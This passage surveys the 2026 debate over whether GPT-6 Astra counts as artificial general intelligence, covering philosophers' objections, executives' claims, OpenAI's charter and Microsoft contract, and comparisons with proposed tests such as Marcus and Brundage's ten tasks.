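Another objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan, another commenter, noted that this conflicts with the Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address. The man in Searle's thought experiment could answer questions about hypothetical situations perfectly by following the rulebook. Their reply is therefore adequate if "understanding" means a practical ability, but it assumes this definition, which Searle disputed.

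### Bodies, goals, learning and mistakes

Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues answer that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They call the requirement a bias in favour of humans. Daniel Story replies that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks that need no body, as DeepMind does, but that would make it easier for a chatbot to meet.

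Will Conner made the different point that the body may matter because it lets a creature act, see what happens and adapt. This objection is weaker against agents than it was against the chatbots of 2023, because agents can run a program, read the error message and try again.

Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't set their own goals and usually act only when a user asks. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they say would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly but never spoke first. Conner considered this argument far too brief, because general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. The oracle is a reasonable example of intelligence without initiative. But Chen and colleagues' definition covers almost all cognitive tasks, and some of these consist largely of noticing what needs doing. For example, a shopkeeper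 who gives good answers but waits for instructions is doing the job badly.

The usual objection about learning is that children need far fewer examples than language models. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as one who took a year. That answers the objection if intelligence is a level of skill, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, so the two sides mainly disagree about what "intelligence" means. Elisa Freschi thought the difference in data was so large that models must learn differently from babies, who learn by recognising patterns. David Duffy answered that needing more data doesn't prove that the two processes have nothing in common.

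Finally, Chen and colleagues say that making things up doesn't disqualify a model from being generally intelligent, because people also have false memories and state them confidently. Freschi replied that models make different kinds of mistakes. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of their answers are least reliable, while a language model's errors are much harder to predict. This objection has some support, since GPT-6 Astra often gives a false answer when the right response would be "I don't know". That is a serious weakness in self-knowledge, but a person with the same weakness would still count as generally intelligent.

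### Whether one mind can be "more general" than another

Kenny Easwaran, also writing on Daily Nous, questioned the idea of general intelligence itself. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, which can run any program that another computer can run. Easwaran thinks people have wrongly applied this idea to intelligence. In his view, humans are clearly more general than thermostats, and probably more general than plants and many animals. But other animals, governments, Wikipedia and some neural networks may be good at a different range of things than humans are, with neither being more general.

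*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, makes a similar argument. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and not in another. It also criticizes the comment for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind superintelligence and robots from films.

Chen and colleagues accept that there is no exact threshold, but say people can still recognise clear cases, since humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. This is true, but it doesn't settle the case of a system that can prove theorems and can't reliably run a shop, because such a system is unlike both examples.

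A forum post from later in February, *AGI is Here*, openly tried to set a low threshold. Its author called Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 "minimum viable AGI" because they could think, plan, achieve goals, and meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can. The author excluded making a peanut butter sandwich, blaming the harness and the state of robotics. Meaningfully attempting tasks is a very weak criterion, since a system can attempt a task and fail. One commenter said the models' competence fell off steeply outside coding. The author told another that the post was not a rigorous argument and came largely from alarm at how fast AI was improving.

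### What Brockman and Huang said

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman told journalists at a briefing that users could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account of the briefing in The New Stack that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

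Brockman was no more definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened like that. The one criterion he gave was that a system should learn from its users and adapt to their needs, whether by changing its network or by writing notes.

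Brockman had been more specific earlier in the year. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a summary of a podcast, quotes him predicting AGI within a couple of years. He expected it to still be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra doesn't clearly meet that standard. It was tested on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own office work, all done on a computer, and did none of them as well as an employee would have to.

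Huang wrote on social media on September 6 that AGI had arrived, in response to Astra's release (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was his second such declaration of the year. In March he had pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and that it had already arrived for certain tasks, a claim that leaves the word "general" with very little meaning.

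Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Huang's post mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more would soon be in use. These interests are a reason to want a definition and a test, though they don't make the claim false. Information Age reports that OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

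Financial markets reacted little to Huang's announcement. Economists in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) say that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, it should show up in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies with very profitable projects want to borrow, so both should push rates up. This tests whether investors expect explosive growth, but a model could be an AGI by Chen and colleagues' definition without causing any.

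### OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's charter defines AGI, although Brockman didn't use that definition. The definition requires a system to work largely without supervision and to outperform people, not just match them, at more than half of economically valuable work.

The charter doesn't exclude physical work, which makes it hard for a chatbot to qualify. Suppose physical jobs account for 40% of the value of all work and the system can do none of them. To outperform people at more than 50% of the total, it would have to outperform them at more than five-sixths of the remaining work (50/60 ≈ 83%). Today's models are far from that. Todd says that, in practical terms, an employer would have to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job.

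Chen and colleagues would reject this definition for a different reason. They say industry leaders demand qualities like perfect reliability because those are profitable, and that profit may result from intelligence but isn't part of it. Hanna and Bender (2025) say in *The Myth of AGI* that AGI is a vague term and not a real technology on the horizon, and that definitions mostly suit the financial arrangements of whoever writes them.

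For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Under the companies' original 2019 agreement, Microsoft had rights only to technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when a system qualified. The board could therefore end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most valuable systems by declaring them AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, a measure that depends partly on the prices a company charges.

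In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified it, but Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. The panel would have had to choose a definition of AGI and examine the evidence, which no public claim had required.

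The companies later dropped AGI as a trigger. According to Siegler, Brockman told journalists at the Astra briefing that the term no longer had any contractual effect. Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term. Under the 2019 terms, declaring AGI could have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, and under the 2025 terms, the panel would have had to check the claim. In September 2026, Brockman could announce an AGI era without either consequence.

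### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

A week after the release, AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed. It found no generally accepted test, and no direct results for Astra on several of the proposed ones. For the Turing test, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. Some of the other tests need a robot. In the coffee test, proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee.

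Astra's benchmark results don't set it apart from its rivals either. OpenAI's own launch post gives it 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Fable also beat Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, 65.7 to 61.2. If Astra's scores make it an AGI, Fable would seem to be one too.

AGI Society also includes ten tasks from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They wrote the list in December 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, and they treat success on at least eight tasks as strong evidence of generality. The table shows the tasks alongside the evidence for Astra.

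| Task | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | No direct test |
| Do the same for a new novel | Very good at finding details in long texts, but no direct test of understanding a plot |
| Write short biographies without making things up | No direct test, but it often gives false answers to factual questions |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Partial: near-perfect on simple unfamiliar games |
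| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Praise from a legal software company, but no published test |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | No direct test |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | None |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | None |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Partial: new results about prime numbers |
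| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Strong: formalised OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof |

Astra has probably passed one task and has made some progress on two others. There is too little evidence to credit it with any of the other seven, so nobody can show that it has passed eight. This doesn't show that it would fail, because few people have tested it on these tasks under controlled conditions.

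The prime number results are real discoveries. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that limit to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. But Marcus and Brundage ask for a discovery on the scale of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human involvement. The proofs of the most famous problems come closer to that standard, so a count for AI as a whole would be higher than for Astra alone.

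The list is also a demanding definition of AGI. The tasks about books, screenplays and discoveries are beyond almost everyone, and failing all three limits the score to seven. By this standard, hardly anyone would show general intelligence. Chen and colleagues would say that the list confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage can reply that they are judging AI systems whose makers compare them with humanity as a whole, not with one person.

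### What the critics say is missing

On the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) called it impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He was especially pleased that it built explicit symbolic descriptions of the games in ARC-AGI-3, an approach he had advocated for years. But he said that nobody knew how robust this ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world work. He thought Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer. The results on paid work and in METR's tests of judgement fit that prediction well.

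Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has used Astra in his own work. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is odd as an argument against human-level AI, since a system that could do everything Goertzel does would be at his level. The second is more serious but harder to test. Astra's work on prime numbers produced something new, though in answer to a question people had already asked. Bach wants a system that is much more compact than a person, has read far less, and still learns and reasons better. A model could do every human job and still not meet that standard.

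Todd wrote his answer, which was also no, before Astra's release. He considered four well-known definitions, from DeepMind, from Hendrycks and colleagues, from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and from OpenAI's charter. Hinton's requires an AI to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Todd thought that models failed all four because they were still worse than almost everyone at some things:

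- managing anything that takes more than a few days, such as having a bathroom decorated
- finding their way around websites and other visual environments
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat them
- learning from experience over weeks, and knowing how confident to be in what they say.

Some of these gaps have narrowed. Astra is much better at using a computer than earlier models, and it can learn a simple game in fewer moves than a typical successful player. It shows less sign of improvement in managing long projects or detecting its own errors.

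Todd also thinks the choice of definition matters in practice. An AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool, but one that could do almost everything people do would be more like a large addition to the workforce, and it could speed up science and its own development. If people call today's models AGI and then see little change in their lives, they may conclude that AGI is nothing to worry about. He would rather name specific milestones, such as AI that can automate AI research.

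John Schulman, one of the creators of ChatGPT, has asked why AGI still seems far away when chat models are already superhuman. According to daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, his answer is that chat was the wrong approach from the start, because being good at conversation is different from being generally intelligent. Brockman says in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models will lead to AGI. The two views are compatible because Schulman is talking about what companies train models to do, and Brockman about the kind of network they use. A company could train the same kind of network to finish projects instead of to hold pleasant conversations, which is roughly what has happened with agents.

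### Disagreements about words and about facts

The table gives the standard that each person or group applied.

| Who | Standard for AGI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | A psychologists' list of mental abilities | Early and incomplete in 2023 |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Breadth of topics and tasks | Yes, since 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Flexible competence comparable to an individual person's | Yes |
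| Author of *AGI is Here* | Can think, plan, pursue goals and attempt most human tasks | Yes |
| Brockman | None at the launch; earlier, almost any intellectual task on a computer | Yes, in his personal view |
| Huang | None in September | Yes |
| Marcus | Eight of ten varied and mostly difficult tasks | No |
| Toby Walsh | All human cognitive abilities | Very doubtful |
| Rebecca Johnson | No existing definition is stable enough | Not established |
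| Goertzel | Includes a creative spark | No |
| Bach | Learns and reasons better than people from less data | No |
| Todd | At least as good as skilled people at most cognitive tasks | No, as of early 2026 |
| Schulman | Something more than conversation | No |

The two kinds of disagreement differ in whether an experiment could settle them. Agüera y Arcas and Bach both know that chatbots can discuss nearly anything and needed an enormous amount of text to learn how. No further test would resolve their disagreement, because one cares about the range of a system's abilities and the other about how it acquired them. Similarly, Chen and colleagues disagree with Todd because they compare a model with one ordinary person, while he compares it with a skilled person in each field.

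Marcus and OpenAI disagree about facts. OpenAI says in its launch post that Astra handles the most demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment", while Marcus expects it to fail often at open-ended tasks. Researchers can test this by giving the model such work and having experts judge the results. Walsh's prediction that Astra will fail at things an eight-year-old can do is also about facts.

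Huang's claim from March is the easiest to test, because an AI that can run a billion-dollar company should also be able to run a smaller one. Two groups have had AIs run shops in San Francisco, and both shops lost money.
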